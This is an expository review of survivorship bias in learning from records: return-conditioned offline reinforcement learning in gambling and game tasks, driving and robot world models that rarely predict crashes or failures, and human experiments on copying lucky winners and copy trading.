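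### What each learner would take from the records

These studies measure distortion in data, but none tested what a system would choose after training on the distorted record. Its choices have to be inferred from how it uses the data.

Suppose a value estimator must choose between start-ups and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If it compares average returns, the missing cases make it greatly overestimate start-ups but don't change its choice. Even after Cochrane's correction, start-ups return 59% a year on average, far more than the index's 17% or so. If it is meant to maximize long-run growth and puts everything into one company at a time, it should compare mean log returns instead. In this period these were about the same, at 15.9% a year for the index and a corrected 15% for start-ups. Start-ups would look better in the uncorrected record, so the estimator would choose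 them and take much more risk for no extra growth.

A frequency imitator trained on the same exits would move away from the most volatile industry. Retail start-ups had the most variable returns in Cochrane's data and made up 19% of financing rounds, but only 25% of those rounds had led to a flotation or acquisition, compared with 45% in health and 46% in information technology. Retail therefore made up only 11% of the exits, although its corrected average return was the highest of any industry. Some of the gap in exit rates may be due to timing, because 68% of retail rounds were in companies that were still private, and many of those may have been too young to exit.

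The learners would also differ on mutual funds. A value estimator trained only on survivors would favour funds that trade heavily and give too little weight to fees. An imitator would become slightly more cautious. If aggressive and long-term growth funds started in equal numbers and closed at the rates Carhart and colleagues found, aggressive funds would make up 46% of the survivors after ten years.

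In the example of the hypothetical founders, the imitator moves towards risk because 80 risk-tolerant founders are still in business at the time of the survey, compared with only 50 cautious ones. It therefore copies the risk-tolerant founders 62% of the time. A value estimator that compares later closure rates finds no difference between the groups. If the risk-tolerant founders did better because they managed risk well, an imitator that copied their willingness to take risks but not their skill would gain nothing.

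## Experiments with agents trained on logged rewards

Researchers have trained agents on logs of past attempts at small games and simulated tasks whose true odds they know, then measured how the agents act. In the best-known experiment, the log contains every failure, but the agent still gambles because its training method ignores the failures whenever someone requests a high reward.

### How return conditioning works

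Learning a policy from a fixed log, without trying anything new, is called offline reinforcement learning. Return conditioning treats it as a prediction problem. Its most familiar form is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 and which uses the same type of neural network as language models. It works like this:

1. For every step in the log, add up the rewards from that step to the end of the attempt. This total is the return-to-go.
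2. Train the network to predict each action from the latest returns-to-go, situations and actions.
3. To use the network, enter a target return and the current situation, and take the action it predicts.
4. Subtract each reward from the target as it arrives, and repeat.

The method does not estimate what an action is worth on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as closer to imitation than to value learning, and warns that it inherits the limits of its data. The method imitates how often actions occur in part of the log, and the target a user enters determines which part.

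Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived what a perfect network would do with unlimited data. It would follow the formula for success conditioning, with reaching the target return R as the definition of success:

π(a|s,R) = β(a|s) × P(R|s,a) / P(R|s)

Here β is the behaviour policy, P(R|s,a) is the chance of getting exactly R after action a in situation s, and P(R|s) is the chance of getting R in situation s across all actions. The formula does not include the other results an action can have. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version for several totals at once, so a developer could request both a high reward and few safety violations. Runs that met both requests by luck would still count in full.

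The method became popular because it is simple and did well on standard tests. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 points across nine combinations of simulated robot and dataset, against 54.2 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions that are rare in the log. But chance plays almost no part in those robot tasks, so what worked once will usually work again.

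### The gambling task

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested return conditioning in tasks where chance affects the reward. In the simplest task, the agent chooses once among three actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles. The training log contains 100,000 steps from a policy that chose at random, so each action makes up a third of it.

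*Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) reuses the task and gives the worst result of each gamble. These worst results and the averages together imply the following payoffs.

| Action | Rewards, equally likely | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | always 1 | 1 |
| Small gamble | 1 or −6 | −2.5 |
| Large gamble | 5 or −15 | −5 |

Suppose someone requests a reward of 1. Every safe choice in the log earned that, and so did half the small gambles. The safe action therefore accounts for two-thirds of the attempts that earned 1 and the small gamble for one-third, and the model chooses them in those proportions. Its average result is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or −0.17, although the safe action would earn 1 every time. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. The model would also choose the small gamble just as often if the possible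 loss were 600 instead of 6.

The same calculation gives the model's behaviour for every reward in the log.

| Reward requested | Safe | Small gamble | Large gamble | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% | −0.17 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −5 |
| −6 | 0% | 100% | 0% | −2.5 |
| −15 | 0% | 0% | 100% | −5 |
| None (the random policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | −2.17 |

The random policy gambled two-thirds of the time, so asking the model for 1 halves the gambling and raises the average by 2 points. The model is more cautious than its data, but it still gambles too much, because never gambling would be best.

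A request for 5 has the opposite effect. Only the large gamble returned 5 in the log, so the model always takes it and does worse than random choice. A request for −15, the worst result in the log, leads to the same behaviour. The survey for economists makes the general point that conditioning on a high return selects actions for their best outcomes instead of their average.

The log includes all the losing bets, but Paster and colleagues explain that the method filters them out by having the model imitate only the successful attempts.

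### Two games with more steps

Paster and colleagues also used two longer games. In Connect Four, players take turns dropping pieces into columns and try to line up four. The opponent played perfectly, except that it had a 20% chance of failing to use the rightmost column when it should. An agent could guarantee a win by playing well to the end, or it could stack four pieces on the right and hope that the opponent didn't block them. Half the log came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that only stacked pieces there.

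The other game was a short version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles while new ones appear in random places. The agent received a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. The log mixed games by a trained expert with games by a player that moved at random.

The table gives each method's score averaged over three training runs. For the two methods that need a target, the table uses the target that worked best. The highest possible average is 1 in the gambling task and Connect Four. In the game 2048, no policy can score above 1. ESPER is Paster and colleagues' own method.

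| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The gambling score of −0.02 is consistent with the predicted −0.17, since the standard deviation across runs was 0.24. CQL solves this task because it compares averages, and the log contains the losses needed to estimate them accurately.

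The Connect Four result is less clear. Return conditioning beat CQL when it used a transformer, scoring 0.8, but lost to it with a simpler network, scoring 0.24. Elsewhere in the paper, Paster and colleagues put the limit of return conditioning at about 0.2.

A rough calculation suggests what the better version was doing. Suppose the stacking player wins a fifth of its games and the good player wins all of them. Stacking then makes up half the games in the log but only a sixth of the wins. A model asked to win would stack in a sixth of its games and score about 0.73. It would again gamble much less often than the players in its data did, but still more often than it should.

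In 2048 an attempt either succeeds or fails, so requesting a return of 1 is the same as success conditioning. The low score means that the model improved too little on a log full of random play. Russo identifies this as the typical fault of return conditioning when the target matches what the developer wants.

Paster and colleagues also checked whether the problem was a lack of data. Training on all 5 million steps of the 2048 log, rather than 5% of them, made no difference to return conditioning but brought ESPER's results closer to its targets.

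### Conditioning on averages

ESPER keeps the idea of entering a target but changes the number attached to each attempt in the log. It has three phases:

1. A network sorts the attempts into groups. The groups should help to predict which actions the agent took, but they should not help to predict what the environment did in response. To enforce this, a second network tries to predict the next situation from the group and the history, and the first network learns to make the group useless for that purpose.
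2. Another network estimates the average return in each group.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned model trains on the log, with the group's average in place of the return each attempt actually earned.

In the gambling task, the first phase rules out any group that contains only winning bets, because such a group would reveal how the coin landed. Wins and losses from the same gamble therefore end up in the same group. Every large gamble gets the label −5, every small gamble −2.5 and every safe choice 1, so a request for 1 now leads only to the safe action.

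Paster and colleagues proved that a model can reliably meet a target only if knowing that an attempt met it gives no extra information about how chance events turned out. In the gambling log, a reward of 5 fails this condition because only a winning bet can produce it, while an average of −5 meets it. They also trained ESPER on the gambling task with several different settings, and the versions whose groups contained information about luck performed worse. When nothing depends on chance, each attempt can have its own group, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning.

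The method requires a fairly good model of how the environment responds, and it trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable.

An average also depends on how the log was collected. Tang and colleagues trained agents on Connect Four games and tested them against opponents of different strengths. ESPER averaged 0.44 against an opponent that played the best move 30% of the time and otherwise moved at random, but −0.42 against one that played it 70% of the time. The Decision Transformer did worse against both, at 0.18 and −0.57. A weak opponent improves the results in the log, as good luck would, and averaging doesn't remove an advantage that nearly every game shared.

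Tang and colleagues instead labelled each attempt with the return it would have earned against the most damaging replies in the log. An agent trained on these labels scored 0.55 and 0.02 against the same two opponents. Such labels can also make an agent too cautious. In one test, the most pessimistic setting did worse than a milder one because the opponent was weak. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) adds that these worst-case labels are accurate only if the outcome depends entirely on the two players' moves. If the game also involves dice, a move can still get a high label because of a lucky roll.

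### When return conditioning works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target:

shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the largest chance, at any step, that the reward or the next situation differs from the expected one, and α is the share of attempts in the log that earned the target return. H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The result also requires the target to fall by each reward received, as in the Decision Transformer.

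With one step, a 1% chance of a surprise and a target that half the log reached, the shortfall is at most 0.04. If only 0.5% of the log reached the target, the limit rises above 2, which guarantees nothing because the reward can't exceed 1. Luck is most harmful when the target is rare, because a rare result is more likely to have depended on luck.

In one example, the shortfall is real even though chance seems negligible. One action always gives a reward of 0.99, while another gives 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0. A model asked for a reward of 1 always picks the second action and averages 0.01. A developer who knows to request 0.99 instead can avoid the problem.

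In another example, no target works. A good action gives a reward of 1 on 99% of tries, but the behaviour policy chose it only 1% of the time. A bad action gives a reward of 1 on 1% of tries, and the policy chose it 99% of the time. Both actions therefore produce equal numbers of successes in the data, so a model given a target of 1 picks each half the time and averages 0.5. Brandfonbrener and colleagues count this as a failure because the best policy averages 0.99. However, the behaviour policy averaged only 0.02, so the model does much better than the policy that generated its data, without taking more risk.

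Return conditioning can also fail when chance plays no part. It learns from the totals of whole attempts, so it can't reliably join the good start of one attempt to the good end of another, as value estimators can. In a 20-step example, the model chooses the better first action only when given a target that fewer than one in ten billion logged attempts would reach. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw a related problem in a simulation where a point had to reach a goal surrounded by a ring of penalties. The log came from random wandering, which rarely earned a positive total, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to earn one. The agents did well when the reward rose smoothly towards the goal.

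A simpler alternative is to sort the attempts by return and imitate only the best few per cent. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that its theoretical guarantees closely resemble those of return conditioning, though it discards any useful information in the weaker attempts. It is also just as exposed to luck. In the gambling log, a sixth of the attempts earned 5, so an agent that copied the top 10% would always take the large gamble, while one that copied every attempt worth at least 1 would gamble half the time.

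In the most recent comparison, from the 2026 survey for economists, return conditioning does well in a task with a lot of randomness. A simulated shop has 20 periods to sell 30 perishable items. It sets a price from 1 to 10 in each period, demand is random, and every unsold item costs $2. The log contains 500 attempts by a pricing policy that was already good. The table compares each method's average return with that of the best possible policy.

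| Method | Share of the best possible return |
|---|---|
| Return conditioning, simple network | 97.0% |
| Imitating the whole log | 96.8% |
| Decision Transformer | 96.3% |
| CQL | 92.6% |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 24.7% |

Return conditioning made little difference here, since plain imitation did about as well. The survey attributes the good results to the quality of the log and the small number of periods. Another reason may be that luck partly evens out in the total over 20 periods. When the logged prices were 90% random, both return-conditioned methods fell to 86%, while plain imitation stayed at 95% or more and CQL near 92%.

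Fitted Q-iteration estimates the value of actions without treating rarely tried ones differently. It picks the action with the highest estimate, which is often one with little data in the log and an estimate that is too high. Repeated rounds of estimation compound the error. The resulting optimism comes from missing data on actions that nobody took, which is a different gap from the one survivorship bias leaves.

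### How pessimism can produce safe agents

Many offline methods deal with this gap through pessimism, which means assuming the worst about actions and situations the log doesn't cover. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that pessimism can keep an agent safe even when the rewards in its log are wrong.

In one test, Li and colleagues used a simulated one-legged robot that was meant to hop forward quickly without falling. They replaced the true rewards in its log with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Agents trained on these logs often performed much better than the policy that had produced the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged that. The researchers report the effect for several algorithms, including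 CQL and the Decision Transformer, on dozens of datasets.

The explanation uses a small grid that contains a key and some lava. The true reward is 1 for touching the key and −1 for touching the lava. Attempts that touch the lava end at once, and the others run to the time limit. An agent that reaches the key can stay there for the rest of the attempt.

Suppose an attempt can last up to ten steps, all the logged rewards are zero, and a pessimistic agent assumes a reward of −1 for every step the log doesn't cover. A path that ends in lava after three steps scores −7 because seven steps are missing, while a path that lasts all ten steps scores 0. The agent avoids the lava because the data stop there, even though it has no information that lava is bad. In Li and colleagues' test, a pessimistic agent reached the key with all three kinds of false reward, while an agent that imitated the log failed.

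Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent in effect maximises the logged reward subject to staying within situations that the log covers. For a wrong reward to do no harm, then, the agent must be pessimistic enough, and staying within those situations must go along with behaving well. It often does, because people stop a robot that is about to break something, or let only competent operators collect data. They warn that the data can also be biased towards bad behaviour, in which case even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour.

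The result is relevant to survivorship bias because the lava attempts end early, as a closed firm's accounts do. If an action was always fatal and the log omits every attempt that included it, a pessimistic agent will avoid that action because it is unknown, so the missing failures make the agent more cautious.

Pessimism protects much less against an action that some people survived by luck. If someone deleted every losing bet from the gambling log, about 16,700 large gambles would remain, all of which paid 5. Pessimistic methods commonly subtract a penalty that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, which here would be under 0.01 times some constant. Unless that constant were very large, the agent would choose the large gamble over a guaranteed 1. ESPER's group averages would be wrong in the same way, because the large gamble's label would change from −5 to 5. The return-conditioned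 model would respond to a request for 1 or 5 as before, since it never used the losing bets.

### From small tasks to larger systems

The gambling result should hold for much larger models, because the formula behind it already assumes a perfect network and unlimited data. But a larger system's results may depend less on luck if it has more information. For example, an agent that could predict when its Connect Four opponent would fail to block could stack on the right in those games and win every time. That agent would be right to learn from the stacking wins in the log. Whether a logged success was lucky therefore depends partly on what the learner can observe.

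The choice of target return also matters a lot. Paster and colleagues could find the best target by trying many in the game itself, which a hospital or a power company couldn't safely do. A common shortcut is to request the highest return in the log. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal chance and another gives 6 or 4. An agent using the shortcut picks the first action, although its average reward is 0 and the second's is 5. In a simulated driving task, the shortcut led to a crash every time the car ahead braked.

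None of these experiments trained the same learner both on a complete log and on that log with the failures removed. Tang and colleagues came closest, in tests with simulated robots that an adversary tried to disturb. They removed low-scoring attempts from their logs and then mixed in different amounts of partly random behaviour. For the one-legged robot, the Decision Transformer's worst-case return rose from 112 with very little random behaviour to 330 with ten times as much. But the standard deviation of the 330 figure was 287, and the other two robots showed no such gain. The added attempts were also new, so the experiment can't show what restoring the deleted ones would have done.

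## Experiments with driving models that rarely saw a crash

Unlike the gambling agents' logs, which included every losing bet, the logs used to develop self-driving cars contain almost no crashes. This matters most for a world model, a system that predicts what follows from a candidate action. Before a car turns or brakes, the model can generate a short video of what the car's camera would see after each possible manoeuvre. A planner scores the videos and picks the manoeuvre with the best score. Together, the model and planner estimate the value of each manoeuvre, so they will overrate dangerous ones if the videos leave out crashes.

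*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested whether this happens.

### Why driving logs end safely

Crashes are rare on public roads, and nobody can cause them on purpose to collect data. The drivers who record the logs also resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so the dangerous moments in the logs almost always ended well.

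Suppose pedestrians step out in front of 1,000 logged cars, and all but one of the drivers brake in time. A model trained on this log learns that pedestrians who step out are almost never hit. That is true when the car brakes, but the log has almost no examples of a car that kept going.

Driving logs have survivorship bias, and like other offline data, they don't show what happens after actions that nobody took. A model trained to imitate actions in proportion to their frequency in the logs would brake, as the drivers did. The planner is at greater risk because it uses the world model to predict the results of manoeuvres that good drivers avoid.

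### Real accidents without their endings

The Wisconsin researchers took 100 dashcam recordings in which the car carrying the camera was in a collision. They gave each world model a single frame and the path the car took, but no information about how anyone else would move. The predictions started about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Annotators watched the generated videos without knowing which model had made them, and recorded whether each one showed a collision.

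Two existing models, Vista and GEM, seldom predicted the crash from any starting point. From 0.5 seconds before impact, when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 7 metres away, Vista predicted a collision in 9% of scenes and GEM in 12%. The researchers' own "neutral world model" predicted one in 86%. They had trained it on 7,700 clips of routine city driving and 7,939 clips from accident videos, 6,194 of which showed a crash.

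The older models left the crash out in several ways. In one scene, a van crossed the camera car's path and the two collided. In Vista's version the van vanished, and in GEM's the camera car stopped, although GEM had been instructed to keep it moving. In another scene, the camera car hit the back of the car ahead. In Vista's version the two cars moved at the same speed, so the gap never closed, and in GEM's the car in front accelerated away.

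The most common error in both models was leaving the path they had been given. In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, the model left the path, the gap stopped closing or all motion froze. Some of these errors may come from poor control or poor video quality, rather than from learning to predict that dangerous situations end safely. They would still mislead a planner into attributing the results of one manoeuvre to another.

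### False alarms

A model that predicted a crash every time would have scored 100% on this test, so the researchers also tested the models on 50 calm clips from the same collection of accident videos. Vista and GEM each predicted a collision in one clip (2%), and the neutral model did so in four (8%). On 100 clips of routine city driving from another dataset, no model predicted a collision in more than one. The neutral model was therefore responding to the scene and not just to the look of dashcam footage.

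The calm clips came from well before each accident, so they were probably easy to tell apart from the last half-second before a crash. A harder test would use near misses, which look just as dangerous but end safely. The study doesn't report false alarms on those.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when crashes are rare. If one clip in 1,000 were about to end in a crash, a model that caught 86% of crashes and raised false alarms on 8% of other clips would raise about 94 alarms for every crash it caught. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise about 13. Crashes were also far more common in the neutral model's training data than in ordinary driving. After the researchers repeated clips of turns to balance the manoeuvres, 41% of its training examples showed a crash.

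### From predictions to choices

To see whether better predictions led to better choices, the researchers connected Vista and the neutral model to the same planner. It scores each video like this:

score = gate × (5 × safety margin + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

The gate is 1 if the car stays more than half a metre from everyone else throughout the four-second video. Otherwise it is 0.5 × t/4, where t is the number of seconds until the car gets that close. A close approach after one second therefore cuts the score to an eighth.

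In one frame from a test with a pedestrian dummy, carrying on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98 with the neutral model's videos. With Vista's videos, carrying on scored 0.75 and braking scored 0.59, so the planner chose to drive towards the dummy.

The scoring rule and its settings were the same for both models, and the rule penalised collisions heavily. The dangerous choice came from underestimating the likelihood of a collision, not from a scoring rule that favoured risk. The progress term rewards moving forward when the world model predicts a clear road and slowing down when it predicts a conflict, so missing a conflict could both remove the collision penalty and add a reward for speed.

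The table shows the results of two tests. The first used 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. In each scene, two driving systems each proposed a path, and only one of the paths was good. The second test used a research van and a dummy on a cart that the researchers pulled across the road.

| Test | Vista | Neutral model | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score | 0.637 | 0.783 | 0.959 |
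| Carried on before the dummy crossed | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Braked once the dummy was crossing | 30% | 100% | 100% |

In every benchmark scene, the good path scored above 0.9 and the bad one below 0.2. The averages therefore imply that the planner picked the good path roughly 60% to 65% of the time with Vista and about 80% with the neutral model, compared with 50% for random choice.

In the tests with the dummy, the neutral model made three errors, each time braking too early in the last frame before the dummy began to cross. Vista's errors were more dangerous, because it selected the option to keep driving in 21 of the 30 frames in which the dummy was crossing.

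The dummy test used 60 frames from only six trials, and the researchers selected the frames by hand. Frames from the same trial resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 60 separate encounters would. A person drove the van slowly throughout. Neither model controlled it, and the neutral model couldn't have, because it needs about 23 seconds to generate each video.

### How much the missing crashes explain

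The study did not include a version of the neutral model trained without accident videos, so it can't isolate their effect. The model also differs from Vista and GEM in its training method, which gives extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. Its training footage came from the same collection as the test accidents but did not include the test videos.

The path supplied to the models may also have helped one that had learned what crashes look like. In the predictions that started 0.5 seconds before impact, the path continued after the collision, so an abrupt stop in it could have revealed the crash. This can't explain the results with the dummy, where no crash took place and the candidate paths were to carry on or brake.

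A model may also miss a crash because it lacks information about the particular scene. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that emerges from a side street after the model's input ends. If the input contains no sign of the car, a model can generate a plausible video without it, however many crashes it trained on. This could explain some of the misses two seconds before impact, but it is less convincing at half a second, when the other vehicle is usually in view.

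Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in an earlier study, *ReSim*. They trained a driving world model with and without simulated driving data, some of it from an agent that steered and changed speed at random. They then used each version to choose between two paths in 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes. The version trained with simulated data scored 74.1 out of 100, compared with 69.7 for the version without it and 59.2 for Vista. The best possible score from choosing between these paths was 94.2.

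The simulated data therefore added 4.4 points, less than a third of the 14.9-point gap between ReSim and Vista. The rest came from other differences, including how each system turned its predictions into scores. If the Wisconsin result breaks down similarly, missing crashes would explain only part of the neutral model's advantage. The simulated clips made up about 2% of ReSim's training examples, so their number alone is unlikely to explain the gain. But they added unusual manoeuvres as well as crashes, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

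### Robots that always seem to succeed

World models for robots show the same kind of error. Their training data consist mainly of successful demonstrations, because developers often discard failed ones. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 versions of such models on actions that should fail, such as gripping an object too weakly or letting go too early. The models often predicted success anyway, which the researchers call optimism bias.

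After more training on mostly successful demonstrations, the smaller version of DreamDojo, a robot world model, completed 92% of ordinary tasks in its videos, up from 14%. Its score for predicting failure when the action should fail dropped from 48.7 to 23.1 out of 100. The larger version also improved on ordinary tasks, but its failure score stayed at 12.8.

The smaller model's drop is only partly a rise in optimism. Before the extra training, its videos showed failure on most ordinary tasks too, and a model that rarely shows a task being completed will seem good at predicting failure, whatever the action.

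*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can learn to ignore actions. If the data contain only one action for each starting scene, the model can predict every recorded ending from the scene alone. For example, if every video that starts with a robot arm above a cup ends with the arm holding it, the model doesn't need to learn that a weak grip would drop the cup. Driving logs also contain only one action for each starting scene, because each moment on the road happens only once.

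### Adding failures to the data

Xu and colleagues tried to repair existing models with a method called CureWM:

1. Take a successful demonstration and change the robot's actions from a certain point on, for example by making it release the object early.
2. Carry out the changed actions in a simulator or on a real robot, and record whether they succeed. Some still do.
3. Train the model further on these failures and successes, together with the original data.

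The researchers tested the method on 484 simulated failures held out of this training. A model trained further on only the original data rated 80% of them as likely successes, while four models trained with CureWM rated 30% to 43% that way. In a separate test on a real robot arm, 27 of 30 predictions for failed actions were classed as resembling success without the added failures in training, and 10 of 30 with them.

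Lower optimism doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because a model can rate everything lower. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On the main set of simulated tasks, this rose from 49.5%, no better than chance, to 74.3%. The share of successes that the model wrongly rated as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the model rated nearly everything as a failure, so it rated almost no failures as successes.

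The kind of failure also mattered. The original data already included some failed attempts, and repeating them more often barely reduced the optimism. Xu and colleagues then compared 140 new failures from the robot's ordinary attempts with 140 made by altering successful demonstrations. The ordinary failures lowered the model's ratings of good and bad actions alike, leaving a gap of 0.014 between them. The altered demonstrations left a gap of 0.124, perhaps because they gave the model examples of two different endings from the same start. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of their failures, which could also explain the larger gap.

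Better predictions did not make the robots more successful. In one experiment, further training on failed and successful grasps reduced a robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. The same network predicted outcomes and chose actions, so it may have learned to copy the failed actions. When the researchers stopped it from learning those actions, it opened the drawer 20 times, and its success at closing a pair of doors rose from 23 of 30 attempts to all 30. Training for longer on the original mixture restored most of the lost performance. Failures that help a model estimate how well an action will turn out can therefore harm a model that copies actions as often as they appear in its data, unless the developer marks them as examples to avoid.

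Driving researchers have proposed similar remedies. *AD-R1* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) described an optimistic bias in driving world models a year before the Wisconsin study and proposed an "impartial" model to correct it. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has poor drivers make mistakes in a simulator and lets the consequences play out. An expert driving program labels every moment with what the car should have done. The world model learns the consequences of the mistakes, while the part that imitates actions learns only from the expert's labels.

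Qu and colleagues also point out that planners tend to choose manoeuvres their world model overrates. This can happen even if the model underrates manoeuvres as often as it overrates them. Suppose ten manoeuvres are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The manoeuvre with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 1.5 on average. Adding failures to the training data can correct a general bias towards safe endings, but some of this overestimation will remain as long as the estimates are imprecise.

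SAFER completed 95% of its simulated routes on average, more than any method Qu and colleagues compared it with. This result can't be credited to the staged failures alone, because the planner also subtracts a penalty for the predicted chance of a collision and the system keeps learning from its own driving. The staged failures are meant to make the estimate of danger more accurate, while the penalty makes the car more cautious at any given estimate.

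## Experiments with people who are shown the winners

People often choose which examples to look at, whereas a driving model learns from whatever data its developers provide. In several of the experiments below, participants could see losers as well as winners, and many looked mainly at the winners. Researchers can also randomly assign which examples people see, to test whether the examples change their choices.

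### Copying the best player

In *Imitation and luck*, Offerman and Schotter (2009) gave people risky decisions in which luck affected the result. Before deciding, some participants could look up earlier players who had faced the same problem, in a list ranked by success. They tended to imitate the most successful players, although this wasn't the best strategy in any of the tasks. Their choices looked more risk-seeking than those of participants who couldn't look anyone up. According to an earlier version of the paper (2007), the players they copied were "lucky risk seekers", and the list could have given participants information that would have helped them solve the problem.

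One task was a takeover game. In the usual version, a company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any bid that covers it, but the buyer bids without knowing it. If the buyer bids 60, the owner sells only when the company is worth 60 or less to the owner. On average, the buyer then gets a company worth 30 to the owner and 45 to the buyer, and loses 15. A lucky buyer can get a company worth 90 to the buyer and gain 30.

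Every bid above zero loses money on average, which economists call the winner's curse. But the largest possible gain is half the bid, so high bidders will tend to appear at the top of a ranking by profit. Offerman and Schotter also used a version with a loser's curse, in which people tend to bid too little and miss good deals. Imitating successful players made the winner's curse worse but reduced the loser's curse, so it did harm only when higher bids were a bad idea.

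Copying can also help when players do well because they make better decisions. In experiments by Merlo and Schotter (2003), people who had watched someone do relatively well went on to make far better decisions than people who had watched someone do relatively badly.

### A gamble with known odds

In *When Imitating Successful Others Fails*, Van Tilburg and Mahadevan (2019) used a simpler task in which everyone knew the odds. Participants chose six times between a sure $1.10 and a coin flip for $2 or nothing. Someone who always plays safe earns $6.60, and each gamble lowers the expected total by ten cents. Nobody can earn more than $6.60 without gambling, so everyone at the top of a ranking must have gambled and been lucky.

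In the first experiment, 96 people each saw the choices and earnings of one supposed earlier player, whom the researchers assigned at random.

| Player shown | That player's gambles | That player's earnings | Average gambles by people who saw this player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful | 5 of 6 | $11.10 | 2.56 |
| Average | 2 of 6 | $6.40 | 1.59 |
| Least successful | 5 of 6 | $1.10 | 1.33 |

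The most and least successful players had gambled the same number of times. A frequency imitator would have gambled equally often after seeing either one, but people gambled nearly twice as often after seeing the winner. A value estimator that relied only on the example would have gambled every time after seeing the winner and never after seeing the loser. People shifted in the same directions, but less. They knew the odds, so they could have ignored the example and earned the most on average by never gambling.

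Gambling more was a mistake, but it cost participants little. People who saw the winner gambled 1.23 more times on average than those who saw the loser, which lowered their expected total by about 12 cents. The paper gives a difference of 74 cents, but this doesn't fit the payoffs it describes. Only one randomly chosen participant was paid their earnings from the task, so each extra gamble lowered a participant's expected pay by about a tenth of a cent. Some may have gambled simply because it was more fun.

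This experiment lacked a control group that saw no other player, so it can't show whether seeing the winner encouraged gambling or seeing the others discouraged it. The second experiment, with 208 people, added a control group and let the other participants choose which of the three players to see. Among those given the choice, 56% chose the average player, 33% the most successful and 11% the least successful. Those who chose the most successful player then gambled 3.22 times on average, compared with 1.89 times in the control group.

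People who already liked gambling may have been more interested in the winner, though. It is fairer to compare everyone who had the opportunity to see a player with everyone who didn't, because the researchers assigned that opportunity at random. The published averages imply an average of 2.36 gambles in the first group and 1.89 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the third experiment, 381 people could look at a player with any of the 28 possible results, or at nobody. About 63% looked at someone. Of these, 37% chose the player with the highest earnings and 11% the one with the lowest. As before, those who chose the top player gambled more, 3.22 times on average compared with 2.20 for people who looked at nobody. Making the payoffs ten times larger had no detectable effect. Because people chose whether to look and at whom, this experiment also can't separate the effect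 of seeing a winner from existing differences between people who want to see one and people who don't.

### Copy trading

Copy-trading platforms let users automatically repeat another investor's trades. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) reports data from four platforms, where the top 5% of copied traders accounted for between 61% and 93% of all copying relationships. The largest platform, eToro, ranked nearly 194,000 users, so a trader has to be very successful to reach the top of its list.

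Apesteguia and colleagues tested the effect of copy trading on 176 students in Heidelberg. Each participant chose one of four assets, all with a starting price of 100, and could sell it at any time over 40 periods. The last column of the table follows from the rules for each asset.

| Asset | Usual change per period | Chance of a crash to 50 per period | Average price if held to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
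| A | none | none | 100 |
| B | up 5% or down 4% | none | 122 |
| C | up 5.5% or down 3% | 1% | 127 |
| D | up 10% or down 3% | 4% | 118 |

Asset D is the riskiest. It has an 80% chance of crashing before the end, but the few who hold it without a crash can make several times their money. Participants knew these rules and could run as many simulations as they liked before choosing.

Everyone chose an asset in two rounds. Before the second round, the 80 people in the baseline group received no new information. Another 48 saw a list of what all 80 baseline players had chosen and earned in their first round, with the highest earners at the top. A third group of 48 saw the same list and could also copy one of those players. Copiers received that player's second-round earnings, without knowing the amount or which asset the player had chosen in that round.

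In the second round, 32.5% of the baseline group chose asset D, compared with 47.9% of the group that saw the list. In the copying group, 65% either chose D or copied someone who had held it in the first round. Even among those in the copying group who chose for themselves, 51.6% chose D.

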